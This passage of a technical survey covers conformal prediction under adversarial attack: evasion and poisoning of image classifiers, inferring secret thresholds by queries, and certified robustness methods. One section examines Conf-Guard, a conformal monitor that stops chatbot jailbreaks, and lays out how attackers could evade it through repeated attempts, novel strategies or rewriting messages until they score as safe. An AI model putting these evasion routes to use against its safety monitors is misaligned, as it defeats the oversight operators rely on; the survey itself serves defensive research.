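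An attacker who could only query the model did less well. On the TRADES classifier described earlier, an attack called Square, which never sees the weights, raised the average from 1.51 labels on clean images to 2.16 after 1,000 queries, compared with 4.02 for OPSA. Access to the weights doesn't explain the whole gap, because APGD, an attack that uses them to compute gradients, reached only 2.64. This is probably because APGD is designed to make the top answer wrong, and once that happens, further changes to the image don't serve its objective. On classifiers trained with four other defences, OPSA raised the average by 0.03 to 0.22 labels more than the best general-purpose attack in three cases and by less than that attack in the fourth.

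Knowing the threshold itself mainly makes an attack more precise. An attacker who wants the set {dog} for a photograph of a wolf has to push the score for "wolf" above the threshold while keeping the score for "dog" below it. Overshooting may produce an empty set, which looks suspicious. Knowing the threshold also lets the attacker stop at the smallest change that works and check whether the attack will succeed before submitting a case.

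But the threshold is hard to hide from anyone who has the score function. In the earlier example, the set {dog, wolf} alone shows that the threshold lies between the scores of "wolf" (0.75) and "fox" (0.90). An attacker can then submit an input with a label that scores about 0.82, and whether the set includes that label shows which half of the interval contains the threshold. Ten such queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, narrow it to less than 0.0002. An attacker who can't see any prediction sets can estimate the threshold by collecting 999 labelled examples of the same kind and taking the 900th smallest score. The coverage levels of the estimated and real thresholds would typically differ by little more than one percentage point.

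An attacker who knows the threshold gains nothing from the calibration set when carrying out an evasion attack on ordinary split conformal prediction, because the prediction set depends on the calibration data only through the threshold. The calibration set is much more useful to an attacker before the operator computes the threshold, because a poisoner who can find and replace the highest scores does far more damage than one who has to replace scores at random.

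### Noise that the attacker can't predict

The random numbers used in a defense are the closest thing it has to a cryptographic key. RCP1, which Zargarbashi and colleagues propose in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, adds random noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, then scores the noisy versions. With a stricter threshold, it also guarantees coverage for altered images (the next section explains the certificate behind this). However, they warn that the guarantee holds only on average over the noise, and that an attacker can break coverage if the noise is fixed.

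Suppose the attacker changes a photograph $x$ to $x + \delta$ and the defender adds noise $\varepsilon$, so the model receives $x + \delta + \varepsilon$. An attacker who doesn't know $\varepsilon$ has to find a change $\delta$ that works for most of the values $\varepsilon$ could take. If the attacker knows $\varepsilon$ in advance, $x + \varepsilon$ is a fixed image, and the attacker can tailor $\delta$ to it as in any other evasion attack.

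Testing on clean images wouldn't reveal the weakness of reusing a random seed, because the coverage guarantee holds for those images even when the noise is fixed. The attacker may not need to know the seed. If the defender adds the same noise every time, the attacker can submit slightly different images and keep the one whose prediction set omits the true label.

Drawing new noise for every submission solves this but still lets an attacker try repeatedly. If coverage under attack is 90% on average and an attacker submits the same altered image ten times, the chance that at least one of the ten sets omits the true label can be as high as $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A system is safer if it acts on the first answer and refuses repeat submissions.

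An operator who relies on a noise-based guarantee has to keep the noise unpredictable. An operator who expects poisoning has good reason to hide the calibration data until the threshold is set. Hiding the threshold itself protects very little. Hiding the model can slow an attacker down, but similar models are often available.

### Calibrating on attacked data

A better defense uses a procedure that can be public. If coverage fails because the calibration set contains no attacked examples, the defender can attack the calibration examples too.

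Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of conformal prediction under strong attacks in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*. Coverage held up well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 even when the attack completely defeated the classifier. The same adversary had attacked both the calibration and test images, so this result doesn't contradict the evasion experiments.

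The sets also became much larger. With ordinarily trained classifiers, they contained almost every label, compared with averages of 1.03 and 2.39 labels on clean images. A strong attack pushes the true label's score close to the maximum on most calibration images, which raises the threshold so high that hardly any label scores above it.

Training the classifier on attacked images helped a great deal. With the standard form of this training, prediction sets under a strong attack averaged 2.5 labels on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 18 on a dataset of 200 bird species. Liu and colleagues also adjusted the training to make the sets smaller, which reduced the CIFAR-100 average to 11.6. The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the defender has to know the attack to apply it to the calibration set.

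Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when the defender gets the strength wrong. Suppose the attack raises the scores of cases near the threshold by about $c$ per unit of strength, and let $g$ be the density of scores there. Calibrating at strength $\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}$ raises the threshold by about $c\,\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}$, and an attack of strength $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ raises the test scores by about $c\,\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$. For small attacks, this gives

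$$\text{coverage} \approx 1 - \alpha - g\,c\,(\varepsilon_{\text{test}} - \varepsilon_{\text{cal}}).$$

(The bound in their first theorem counts the difference between the strengths twice, because of a slip in the algebra, but it points the same way.)

Their experiments with an ordinarily trained image classifier on CIFAR-10 fit this well. Each extra 1/255 of attack strength lowered coverage by about 0.65 percentage points. Against an attack of 14/255, calibrating at 8/255 gave 85.2% coverage and calibrating at 16/255 gave 90.9%. With calibration at 8/255, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. Calibrating at 16/255 shifted this range of attacks to 13/255 through 18/255 without widening it. The prediction sets contained around eight of the ten labels throughout.

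The pattern changed when the classifier had been trained on attacked images. All the rows below use a threshold calibrated at 8/255:

| Attack strength in training | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, test attack 8/255 | Coverage, test attack 14/255 | Average set size at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
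| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

In the last two rows, the weakest attack reduced coverage the most. An attacker who knew that the defender had prepared for attacks of strength 8/255 could cut coverage to about 70% by using a quarter of that strength.

The results for these two classifiers are also suspiciously good. They reached 90% coverage with little more than one label per set, while the robust classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested gave the right top answer on only about half of CIFAR-10 images under a strong attack of the same size. A likely explanation is that Qian and Xing used a simple one-step attack for training, calibration and testing. The attack uses the true label to choose which way to shift each pixel, so the shifts contain information about that label, and a model trained on many such images can learn to use it. A weaker attack reveals less about the label.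 If this is right, the classifiers resist one attack method and would do badly against others. Either way, calibrating on a strong attack doesn't guarantee coverage against a weaker one.

Carlevaro and colleagues recalibrate against a list of known attacks, which avoids this particular failure if the list includes the weaker attacks. For each calibration example, the defender runs every listed attack and keeps the highest score that the true label gets on the clean input or any attacked version. Call these worst scores $W_1, \ldots, W_n$, and let $W_{n+1}$ be the worst score for the test example. The defender can't compute $W_{n+1}$, but it is exchangeable with the others, so it is at or below the threshold computed from them with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whichever listed attack the attacker picks, the true label's score is at most $W_{n+1}$.

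This argument holds even if the attacker knows the threshold and chooses a different attack for every case. But a listed algorithm counts as a new attack if it runs for more steps or with a different step size.

The size of the prediction sets depends heavily on which attacks are in the list. For one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the sets held 2.5 labels when the list contained only a one-step attack, 6.3 with a common iterative attack, and 7.1 with four attacks combined. For ordinarily trained classifiers, the combined list produced sets with all ten labels on CIFAR-10, and all 1,000 on ImageNet with changes limited to half that size. The paper also reports smaller sets than ordinary conformal prediction in one comparison (12 labels instead of 36 on Tiny-ImageNet). That can't be a like-for-like comparison, because on the same model and images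 a threshold that is at least as high can't give smaller sets.

### Drawing attackers from a pool

When the attackers are people rather than algorithms, a defender can't list every attack but may be able to sample attackers. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) develops this idea for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot produce content it is supposed to refuse. Many jailbreaks now build up over several harmless-looking messages.

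Their system, Conf-Guard, scores the conversation after each reply. A high score means the conversation looks harmless, and Conf-Guard stops the conversation as soon as the score falls to the threshold. The calibration set contains only malicious conversations, each marked at its first unsafe reply. The lowest score up to and including that reply serves as the nonconformity score for the label "attack", because Conf-Guard stops the conversation in time exactly when this lowest score is at or below the threshold. Calibration then sets the threshold in the usual way. With a 90% target, the probability that Conf-Guard stops a new attack before the user sees an unsafe reply is at least 90%, provided the attack is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

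Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem argue that exchangeability can hold even when an attacker reacts to every answer, if the unit is the whole conversation. In their setup, each conversation comes from an attacker drawn at random from a fixed pool, who then tries as hard as possible to jailbreak the model. The messages within a conversation depend on each other, but the conversations are still exchangeable. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic, since a developer could hire randomly selected red teams (people paid to test a system by attacking it).

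This is mathematically correct, and it answers the common objection that conformal prediction can't handle adaptive opponents at all. But whether the guarantee holds depends on who attacks after deployment. Hiring red teams at random from a pool makes their conversations exchangeable with those of another red team from that pool, but not with those of an attacker from outside it.

If each kind of attacker is at most $B$ times as common after deployment as in the calibration pool, the earlier density-ratio bound implies that at most a share $0.1B$ of attacks succeed on average. Conf-Guard can still meet its 90% target if one in twenty red-teamers uses a technique that always works. But if the technique then spreads until half of all attackers use it, at least half of all attacks succeed.

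The paper includes one test of a change in attackers. Its simulated attacker, a language model, normally uses 13 jailbreak strategies, but here the calibration conversations used ten and the test conversations used the other three. Conf-Guard still met its target in most cases, but the guarantee was "occasionally broken", for example when the score came from a small classifier called LlamaPromptGuard-2. This result is moderately encouraging, although the three strategies were already public, the same language model carried them out, and nobody had designed them to defeat Conf-Guard.

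Calibrating on red-team attacks assumes that real attackers have the same incentives as red-teamers. A red-teamer works for a fee and moves on, while a real attacker may want one particular answer and keep trying. The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds can again be as high as 65%. Attackers also learn from one conversation to the next. Exchangeability allows any adaptation within a conversation but none across conversations. If later conversations are harder to catch, their order matters, and the one the operator cares about always comes last.

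Human attackers may also be harder to recognise than simulated ones. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem tested Conf-Guard on chatbots instructed to comply readily. When it wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations, 12.5% of attacks simulated with Google's Gemini models succeeded, compared with 3.4% of those simulated with OpenAI's GPT models and 47% of those based on messages that human red-teamers had written. The harmless conversations also differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer who wanted to stop 90% of the human attacks would have to interrupt many innocent users.

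The paper doesn't test the premise that the attacker doesn't respond to the threshold. It evaluates many classifiers and thresholds on the same six collections of conversations, so the simulated attacker couldn't have reacted to any particular threshold. A real attacker who has the classifier in use could rewrite a message until its score looks safe, and several of the classifiers are openly available. Part of Conf-Guard's score measures how far a message or reply lies from a reference set of harmless ones. The operator could keep that set secret, but the attacker could build a similar one from ordinary conversations.

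### Who moves last

A defender might try to satisfy the last premise by recording real attacks and recalibrating on them. Whether this works depends on why the attackers chose those attacks.

Suppose clean scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and an attacker can raise any score by up to 10 points. The defender calibrates on clean data and sets the threshold at 90. Larger changes are easier to notice, so the attacker raises scores only as far as 90.1. The attacker leaves a case alone if its score is already above the threshold or can't be raised past it. Every case with a clean score of at least 90.1 − 10 = 80.1 can therefore end up above the threshold, and coverage is about 80%.

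The defender recalibrates on the recorded attacks. About 80% of the recorded scores are below 80.1, and the next 10% are at 90.1, so the new threshold is 90.1. The attackers respond by stopping at 90.2, and coverage rises by a tenth of a percentage point. At this rate, coverage takes about 100 rounds to return to 90%. If the defender instead raises every calibration score by the full 10 points, the threshold immediately becomes 100, and attackers can't push any case with a clean score of 90 or less above it.

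Both calibration sets contain attacked data, but calibrating on the recorded attacks fails because attackers chose them in response to the old threshold. Calibration works with the simulated attacks because they use the largest possible change, which doesn't depend on any threshold. The order of moves therefore matters only if knowing the threshold changes what attackers do.

The same difficulty arises when people with a stake in a model's decision change their data in response to it, as when loan applicants adjust their applications. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) acknowledges that such changes will generally depend on both the score function and the threshold, but assumes that they depend only on the score function to make the problem tractable. It calls this assumption restrictive but typical of research in this area.

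Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem recognise that new jailbreak techniques will make deployed attacks differ from calibration attacks, and leave the problem to future work. One of the remedies they cite is weighted conformal prediction, mentioned earlier, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. If calibration cases come from a distribution with density $p$ and test cases from one with density $q$, each case gets the weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Among the $n+1$ calibration and test cases, the share of case $i$ is

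$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(x_j)}.$$

The threshold is the smallest calibration score such that the calibration cases at or below it have a combined share of at least $1-\alpha$. The rank proof still applies, except that each case's chance of being the test case is proportional to its weight.

An attacker who moves last supplies no fixed density $q$, as Hu and Su argued about fabricated messages. Estimating $q$ from past attacks can make coverage worse. Suppose the calibration set contains equal numbers of two types of attack. Type A has scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and type B between 0.5 and 1. The unweighted threshold for a 90% target is 0.90, which covers every type A attack and 80% of type B. But 90% of last month's real attacks were type A, and reweighting to match lowers the threshold to 0.50. If the attackers then switch to type B, coverage falls to about zero, compared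 with 80% without reweighting.

If the defender uses the higher of the two types' thresholds, 0.95, coverage is at least 90% for each type and therefore for any mixture of them. The defender needs examples of both types but doesn't need to predict how common each will be. Conf-Guard could do the same with its 13 strategies. Its 416 malicious conversations would provide about 32 per strategy if evenly spread, which is enough to compute a 90% threshold for each, although with so few examples the actual coverage could easily be five percentage points off. There would still be no threshold for a strategy that nobody has invented yet.

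## Worst-case and probabilistic coverage under perturbation

Calibrating on attacked data protects only against attacks that resemble those in the calibration set. The alternative is to prove that no alteration within the attacker's limits, even an unforeseen one, can make the prediction set exclude the true label too often. Such a proof requires specifying who chooses the alteration and whether they see the case first. Three definitions of coverage differ on this point, although they are written almost identically.

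### Who picks the perturbation

Let $X$ be a clean input with true label $Y$, and let the perturbation set $B(X)$ be a ball of radius $r$ around $X$. Worst-case coverage, which many papers call adversarially robust coverage, requires

$$P\big(Y \in C(\tilde X)\ \text{for every}\ \tilde X \in B(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

In the definition of worst-case coverage, "for every permitted alteration" is inside the probability, so a case counts as covered only if its true label stays in the prediction set under all of those alterations. With a 90% target, at least 90% of cases must meet this standard. This definition suits an attacker who looks at each photograph and then computes the most damaging change to it.

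Probabilistic coverage replaces the attacker with chance:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X+\varepsilon)\big) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution, independently of the case. Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* as a less demanding goal. Any case may fail under some perturbations, as long as failures make up at most 10% of all draws.

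An intermediate definition applies one fixed perturbation $\delta$ to all inputs:

$$\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le r: \quad P\big(Y \in C(X+\delta)\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

Here "for every" is outside the probability, so the attacker may choose any $\delta$ but must choose it before seeing the cases, like someone who sticks a patterned film over a camera lens.

Suppose there are ten equally common inputs and ten permitted perturbations, and the prediction set misses the true label in ten of the hundred combinations. Coverage then depends on how the misses are arranged:

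| Arrangement of the ten misses | Random perturbation | Worst fixed perturbation | Worst perturbation for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input fails under all ten perturbations | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Each input fails under a different perturbation | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| All ten inputs fail under the same perturbation | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Worst-case coverage implies coverage under every fixed perturbation. That implies probabilistic coverage, because a random perturbation is a mixture of fixed ones. The table shows that neither converse is true.

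*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) puts "for all" after the probability statement, which literally expresses only the intermediate version. However, the paper's proofs never assume that the perturbation is the same for every input, and they establish the worst-case version. Massena and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by letting the altered input be any random variable that always stays within the ball, so the attacker's choice can depend on the case.

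### Raising the threshold

Gendler and colleagues gave the basic recipe for worst-case coverage. It needs the constant $M$ mentioned earlier, a limit on how much any permitted alteration can raise a score:

$$S(\tilde x, y) \le S(x,y) + M \quad \text{for all } x,\ y \text{ and } \tilde x \in B(x).$$

The method calibrates on clean data as usual and then adds $M$ to the threshold, so the prediction set for a received input contains every label that scores at most $\hat q + M$.

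The proof is short. The clean test case is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so by the rank proof its true label scores at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever that happens,

$$S(\tilde X, Y) \;\le\; S(X,Y) + M \;\le\; \hat q + M$$

for every $\tilde X$ in the ball, so the true label is in the prediction set whichever alteration the attacker picks. Worst-case coverage is therefore at least $1-\alpha$.

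The attack still breaks exchangeability for the input that the method receives, so the proof applies the rank argument to the clean input, which the defender never sees but which is exchangeable with the calibration data. The inequality holds for all permitted alterations at once, so the proof needs no assumption about what the attacker knows, which can include the true label, the threshold and $M$.

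In the wolf example, the attack raised the score of "wolf" from 0.75 to 0.88, past the threshold of 0.85. If no permitted alteration can raise a score by more than 0.13, then raising the threshold by that amount, to 0.98, keeps "wolf" in the set. But the method now returns every label with a probability of at least 2%, instead of 15%. On the clean photograph, the set grows from {dog, wolf} to all four animals, adding "fox" (10%) and "cat" (5%). The method has to use the higher threshold on every input because it can't detect which ones someone has altered.

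### Where the limit comes from

There are three main ways to get a useful value of $M$:

- Smoothing averages the score over many noisy copies of the input, which makes the average change slowly whatever the network does.
- Verification software tracks the whole ball of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes limits on each output.
- Lipschitz networks have layers designed so that the outputs can't move farther than the input does.

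Verification bounds the scores separately for each input, and Jeary and colleagues use these bounds in two ways. At test time, the defender can replace each label's score with its lowest possible score in the ball around the received input. That ball contains the clean input, so the replacement is no higher than the label's score on the clean input. Alternatively, the defender can replace each calibration score with the highest score in its ball, which extends Carlevaro and colleagues' argument from a list of attacks to every point in the ball. This adds computation during calibration but none afterwards. Both versions also handle numerical predictions and measures of distance other than the usual one. The computed bounds become loose for large networks, and Massena and colleagues could not run this approach on ImageNet.

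Their own Lipschitz networks did scale to ImageNet. With a radius of 0.02 and a 90% target, the average prediction set held 111 of the 1,000 labels, while an earlier smoothing method with 1,024 noisy copies per image returned all 1,000. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.03, the sets held 1.7 labels on average. Both radii are very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.02 lets the attacker change one colour value of one pixel by five of the 255 brightness steps.

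Smoothing can handle a somewhat larger radius. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, and averages the copies' scores. If an attacker moves the image a distance $r$ in some direction, the noisy copies shift by $r$ along that direction, where their standard deviation is $\sigma$. Their distribution in every other direction stays the same. When $r$ is half of $\sigma$, the distributions of noisy copies for the clean and attacked images overlap heavily. A score between 0 and 1 therefore can't have very different averages on the two, however erratically it behaves at single points. Narrow spikes like those in the earlier thought experiment hardly affect the average.

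Let $\bar S$ be the averaged score and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The exact limit is

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(\tilde x,y)\big) \;\le\; \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(x,y)\big) + \frac{r}{\sigma},$$

so $M = r/\sigma$ if the method uses $\Phi^{-1}(\bar S)$ as its score. For $r/\sigma = 0.5$, an attack can raise an average score of 0.80 to at most 0.91, and the method has to raise a threshold of 0.85 to 0.94.

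The noise makes images harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues used $r = 0.125$ and $\sigma = 0.25$ on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, so the noisy copies lie about 110 times as far from the original as the attacker can move it. The classifier therefore has to be trained on noisy images, and its accuracy before any attack was 75%, compared with 90% for an ordinary classifier. Smoothing an ordinary classifier instead, with even stronger noise, produced prediction sets that contained nine of the ten labels on average.

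*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) identifies a gap in this guarantee. The limit $r/\sigma$ applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute. Gendler and colleagues averaged over 256 noisy copies of the input and treated the result as exact, leaving a bound on the sampling error to future work.

The repaired method uses the computed average itself as the score. This is allowed because every example gets a random score of the same kind, so exchangeability survives. With $N$ copies, a computed average is too low by more than

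$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at most $\beta$, and the same goes for being too high. The method allows for an error of $b$ on the clean image and another on the attacked one, and raises the coverage target by $2\beta$ in case either allowance is insufficient.

These corrections can make prediction sets much larger. With 256 copies and $\beta = 0.001$, $b$ is about 0.12. The first correction raises a threshold of 0.85 to 0.97, the allowance for the attack raises it to 0.99, and the second correction raises it past 1. No score is higher than 1, so the prediction set contains every label. With 10,000 copies, the final threshold would be about 0.97, which still excludes some labels.

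Yan and colleagues found the same problem in practice, where the repaired method alone often returned the full list of labels. They observed that the extra coverage on clean data is roughly $M$ times the density of scores near the threshold. Transforming the scores so that fewer fall near the threshold, and adjusting the training, made the sets up to 4.4 times smaller on CIFAR-10, 5.5 times smaller on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet. Relative to the full list of labels, the average sets would contain about 2, 18 and 59 labels.

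### Certifying the ordinary threshold

An operator who finds these sets too large may prefer to keep the threshold unchanged and ask how low coverage could fall under attack. By the earlier argument, coverage under attack is at least the probability that a true label's clean score is at most $\hat q - M$.

Gendler and colleagues' second theorem estimates this probability as the share of calibration scores at or below $\hat q - M$. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in the proof that means this share can be too high, since it varies from one calibration set to the next. If the limit is tight and the true probability is 78%, the estimate will be too high for about half of all calibration sets. The mistake matters most when data are scarce, since the excess is typically about three percentage points with 99 examples and about one with 999.

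Massena and colleagues' corrected audit is quite precise with many fresh examples. If 78% of 35,000 examples pass, the number used in their ImageNet audit, the binomial calculation certifies coverage of about 76.6% with 99.99% confidence. The audit also gives an upper limit on coverage under attack by counting the true labels that could be in the prediction set after at least one alteration.

RCP1, the method from the previous section that scores a single noisy copy of each image, gets its guarantee by bounding coverage directly instead of scores. For one clean case and one threshold, let $\beta$ now be the probability, over fresh noise, that the prediction set contains the true label. By the overlap argument, no alteration of size $r$ can reduce this probability below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - r/\sigma)$. The calibration images get the same kind of noise, so by the rank proof $\beta$ averages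 at least $1-\alpha$ over cases. Zargarbashi and colleagues show that the bound is a convex function of $\beta$, which means that its average over cases is at least its value at the average. Coverage under attack is therefore at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - r/\sigma\big).$$

The formula also shows how much higher the target has to be to guarantee 90% under attack. With 999 calibration examples:

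| Attack radius divided by noise level | Guaranteed coverage under attack, 90% target | Target needed for 90% under attack | Position of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.9% | 93.7% | 938th |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 96.3% | 963rd |
| 1 | 61.1% | 98.9% | 989th |
| 2 | 23.6% | 99.95% | 1,000th (infinite) |

This approach doesn't estimate an average, so it needs no correction for sampling error and only one pass through the network per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that it processes 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model in under three minutes, while a method with similar set sizes that scores 128 noisy copies of each image takes almost six hours. However, the single-pass approach's prediction set for the same image varies more between runs.

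Measured coverage can be well above the guaranteed level. Gendler and colleagues kept the ordinary threshold but computed smoothed scores from many noisy copies of each input, with $r/\sigma = 0.5$. Under attack, coverage was 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on ImageNet, compared with roughly 30% for unsmoothed scores on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that a better attack on the smoothed score might lower these figures.

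### What worst-case coverage averages over

Worst-case coverage considers every permitted alteration of a clean input, but it still averages over the clean inputs, so selection attacks remain possible. A case is breakable if at least one permitted alteration makes the prediction set exclude its true label. With worst-case coverage of 90%, at most 10% of ordinary cases are breakable on average. By the earlier density-ratio bound, an attacker who makes no kind of case more than $B$ times as common can raise that share to at most $10B$ percent. With $B = 2$, coverage is at least 80% even if the attacker selects cases and then alters them in the worst way. To guarantee 90% against this combined attack, the defender would have to set the target at 95% and also add $M$ to the threshold.

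*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes a closely related distinction for single predictions rather than prediction sets. A pointwise certificate proves that the model's prediction is the same throughout the ball around a particular input. A marginal certificate is weaker. It guarantees only that, over many future inputs, at most some fraction, such as 5%, will be approved even though an alteration has changed their prediction.

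The weaker guarantee takes much less computation. Pointwise certificates from smoothing took 2,000 passes through the network per ImageNet image. The paper replaces them with a rule that approves an image if the model is sufficiently confident about one noisy copy of it. To set the required confidence, the defender runs the pointwise certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images that fail the certificate can be falsely approved, so the defender chooses a confidence level at which the rule rarely approves noisy copies of the images that failed.

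With a radius of 0.14 and a standard network, the pointwise certificate approved 70% of images and the lower-compute rule approved 56%. The lower-compute rule needed 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Its measured false-approval rate was 2.3%, below the 5% limit.

That limit is a share of all inputs, so if the rule approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approved ones could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The paper also warns that the rate can exceed 5% in rare classes and local regions, and it assumes that the attacker is "not in control of data distribution", which excludes selection attacks. A pointwise certificate doesn't need this assumption, because it rejects any unstable images an attacker selects. But it certifies only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. In total, 70% of the images had a pointwise certificate, 56% with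 a correct prediction and 14% with a wrong one.

Worst-case conformal prediction combines a pointwise guarantee with an average one. Adding $M$ to the threshold ensures, for each input, that the prediction set for any altered version contains every label in the ordinary set for the clean version. Selecting inputs can't weaken this pointwise guarantee. But conformal prediction guarantees only on average that the ordinary set contains the true label. RCP1 has no pointwise guarantee, since it bounds only average coverage over cases and noise.

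### Coverage for random perturbations

Ghosh and colleagues argued that protection against the worst perturbation makes prediction sets too large, even on clean and easy images, and that covering most perturbations is often enough. Their algorithm takes one quantile over perturbations and another over examples:

1. For each calibration example, draw 128 random perturbations and compute the score of the true label under each.
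2. Take a high quantile of these scores, at level $1-\tilde\alpha$. This gives one number per example, which most of its perturbations don't exceed.
3. Set the threshold at the quantile of these numbers at level $1-\alpha+s$, where $s$ is a setting between 0 and $\alpha$.

The two levels must satisfy $(1-\alpha+s)(1-\tilde\alpha) = 1-\alpha$. For a 90% target and $s = 0.05$, the outer level is 95% and the inner level is 94.7%. With 999 calibration examples, the algorithm takes the 123rd smallest of the 128 scores for each example, then the 950th smallest of those 999 scores.

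For at least 95% of cases, the number from step 2 is at or below the threshold, and for each of those cases at least 94.7% of perturbations leave the true label in the set. The proof multiplies these two levels to get 90%. It uses the exact quantiles, but the algorithm estimates them from samples, so the guarantee is approximate. The error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size.

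A simpler method achieves probabilistic coverage exactly. The defender adds one random perturbation to each calibration example, which makes a randomly perturbed test case exchangeable with the calibration set, and then calibrates as usual. Zargarbashi and colleagues use this exchangeability as the first step of their proof for RCP1. The two-quantile algorithm also limits how many cases can fail under a large share of their perturbations.

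In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Ghosh and colleagues compared their two-quantile algorithm with ordinary conformal prediction and with Gendler and colleagues' method. On randomly perturbed images, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its 90% target. Gendler and colleagues' method covered far more than 90%, and under the APS score its sets averaged about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. The two-quantile algorithm came close to 90% with sets about 20 labels smaller on both datasets.

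The theorem doesn't apply to these results, however. The main experiment used $\tilde\alpha = 0.1$, which for a 90% target requires an outer level of 100% and so an infinite threshold. The reported sets are far too small for an infinite threshold, so the experiment must have used a lower outer level.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, using classifiers trained on noisy images. The two-quantile algorithm's coverage stayed within two percentage points of 90%, while ordinary conformal prediction's fell below 80% and that of Gendler and colleagues' method exceeded 95%. These tests used only one attack method, and Massena and colleagues list the two-quantile algorithm as uncertified unless one makes assumptions about how the attacker chooses perturbations.

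One of the theorems allows the test perturbations to come from a different distribution than the calibration ones. Its proof works if no set of perturbations has a probability more than $d$ lower at test time than during calibration. (The paper states the condition for densities, but the proof needs this version.) For a 90% target, the formula has no solution if $d$ is above 10%. The theorem may therefore cover a camera whose noise has changed slightly. For an attacker who always submits the most harmful perturbation, $d$ is practically 100%, because random sampling during calibration almost never produces that perturbation.

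### A margin that random noise almost never crosses

The gap between random and chosen perturbations depends heavily on the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, suppose that the score of the true label is linear,

$$S(x+\delta) = S(x) + w\cdot\delta ,$$

where $w$ is a direction of length 1, and that the clean score lies $r/10$ below the threshold.

The attacker's best perturbation is $\delta = rw$. It raises the score by $r$, ten times as much as needed to reach the threshold, so a tenth of the budget would be enough.

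A random perturbation of the same length raises the score by $r$ times the cosine of its angle with $w$. In 3,072 dimensions this cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018. Crossing the threshold requires a cosine above 0.1, about 5.5 standard deviations, which happens about once in 70 million random perturbations. In three dimensions, a random perturbation would cross the same margin 45% of the time.

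Suppose that the method covers 90% of clean cases, and that the true label's score in each covered case lies between $r/10$ and just under $r$ below the threshold. Random perturbations can lower coverage by only about a millionth of a percentage point, so probabilistic coverage is still 90%, but worst-case coverage is zero. Coverage under the worst fixed perturbation is also zero, because all the cases share the direction $w$ and the same $\delta$ therefore pushes every true label's score past the threshold. If each case had its own unrelated direction, a perturbation designed for one would affect the others like a random one.

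Real networks aren't linear, and Ghosh and colleagues' result for ordinary conformal prediction shows that random perturbations can do some harm in practice. But the linear example also shows why sampling perturbations is a poor way to find the worst one. With $s = 0$, the two-quantile algorithm uses the largest score among an input's perturbations, which in theory gives worst-case coverage. In the linear example, the largest of 128 random perturbations typically raises the score by less than $0.05r$, while the attacker can raise it by $r$. Even a trillion draws per image would typically raise it by only about $0.13r$.

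## Coverage over a set of distributions

Worst-case and probabilistic coverage both start from a single clean case and limit how someone may alter it. A third kind of guarantee limits the whole population of test cases instead. Let $P$ be the distribution that produced the calibration examples, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ be a set of distributions around it. Distributional coverage requires

$$P_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } Q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

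In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) set this goal for conformal prediction under ordinary changes in the data. On nine regression data sets, they overrepresented test cases that lay farther along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even under small shifts, ordinary conformal intervals often missed their 95% coverage target.

Here "for every" stands outside the probability, as in the definition with one fixed perturbation, but the guarantee can still cover an attacker who tailors alterations to each case. Any rule for altering cases turns $P$ into some distribution $Q$, and the guarantee applies if $Q$ belongs to the set. The set usually contains every distribution within a stated distance of $P$, so the choice of distance determines which attacks the guarantee covers.

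### Replacing some of the cases

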